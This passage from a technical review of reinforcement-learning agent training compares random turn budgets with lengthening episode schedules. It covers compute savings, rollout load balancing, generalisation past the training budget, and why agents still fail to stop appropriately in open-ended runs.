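Both random budgets and lengthening schedules can reduce the compute used in training. BudgetMix allows an average of 55% of the maximum turns, and the linear and stepwise schedules above allow about 60% and 58%. These figures are limits on the turns an agent may take, so they overstate the savings if most runs end well before the limit.

Random budgets also create a scheduling problem because runs in the same batch have very different lengths. Suppose two inference engines must handle runs with budgets of 12, 10, 6 and 4 turns. If one engine gets the first two runs, it has up to 22 turns of work while the other has up to 10. Liang and colleagues assign the runs with the longest budgets first, each to the engine with the least work so far, which gives each engine up to 16 turns here. In their training, rollout generation was 1.34 times as fast with this method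 as when runs were assigned without regard to budget.

Random budgets have much stronger support than a lengthening schedule for agents that must work under tight limits. BudgetMix and AdaTurn both improved performance at low budgets, and BudgetMix isolated the effect of varying the budget. A lengthening schedule also includes short episodes, but only early in training. Once the limit reaches 50 turns, a success on turn 45 earns the same reward as one on turn 10, so the agent has little reason to keep the quicker strategy. TTI keeps some earlier runs in its training data but gives them less weight than recent ones. *Elastic Horizon* didn't test whether its agents still performed well with a quarter of the turns.

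Lengthening schedules are more useful when the agent has trouble learning from long runs at all. BudgetMix includes some full-length episodes from the beginning, so it may not avoid the instability that TTI's 30-step baseline showed. A developer could combine the approaches by gradually raising the maximum and drawing random budgets below it. Zhu and colleagues compared BudgetMix only with full-budget training, and *Elastic Horizon* compared only fixed, lengthening and adaptive limits, so neither comparison shows which approach works better on the same task.

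Neither approach has strong evidence of helping beyond the longest training budget. BudgetMix's tests stop at its maximum training budget. AdaTurn's tests go beyond its maximum, but it did no better than Mini-o3 at those longer budgets. In the smaller WebArena experiments, TTI's training maximum and the test limit were both 30 steps, and *Elastic Horizon* kept to 50. Reasoning Cache, which splits long reasoning into short rounds, has more direct evidence of helping beyond the training budget, but only for problems without tools.

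### Why open-ended runs remain a problem

An agent can learn to use 5, 20 or 50 turns well and still fail to stop at the right time when it has no limit. When training budgets are random, the agent can use a low number of remaining turns as a signal to finish. AdaTurn also instructs its agent to answer when its turns run out. Neither signal appears in an open-ended run. Announcing a very large budget wouldn't help, because the agent would still have thousands of turns left after it got stuck.

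BudgetMix's rewards don't teach the agent to give up either, because the agent still gets no reward for reporting an obstacle. Tight budgets favor efficient solutions, so an agent may waste fewer turns on tasks it can solve, but this doesn't teach it to recognize when a task is beyond its ability.

Lengthening the episodes may make this problem worse. TTI trains the agent on successful runs, including those in which it succeeded by persisting, but never on runs in which it sensibly gave up. The agent tends to return to the search page after a failure, and without a 30-step limit it could keep doing so for much longer. The controller in *Elastic Horizon* stops lengthening episodes when longer ones no longer help, but the training system makes that decision, so the agent doesn't learn to judge whether its own next turn is worthwhile.

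To learn that, the agent needs training in which stopping at the right time earns more reward than continuing. Rewards for accurate reports on blocked tasks or a small penalty per turn, both discussed earlier, could achieve this whether budgets are random or lengthening. Until an agent has learned to stop reliably, an open-ended deployment still needs a limit in the harness.
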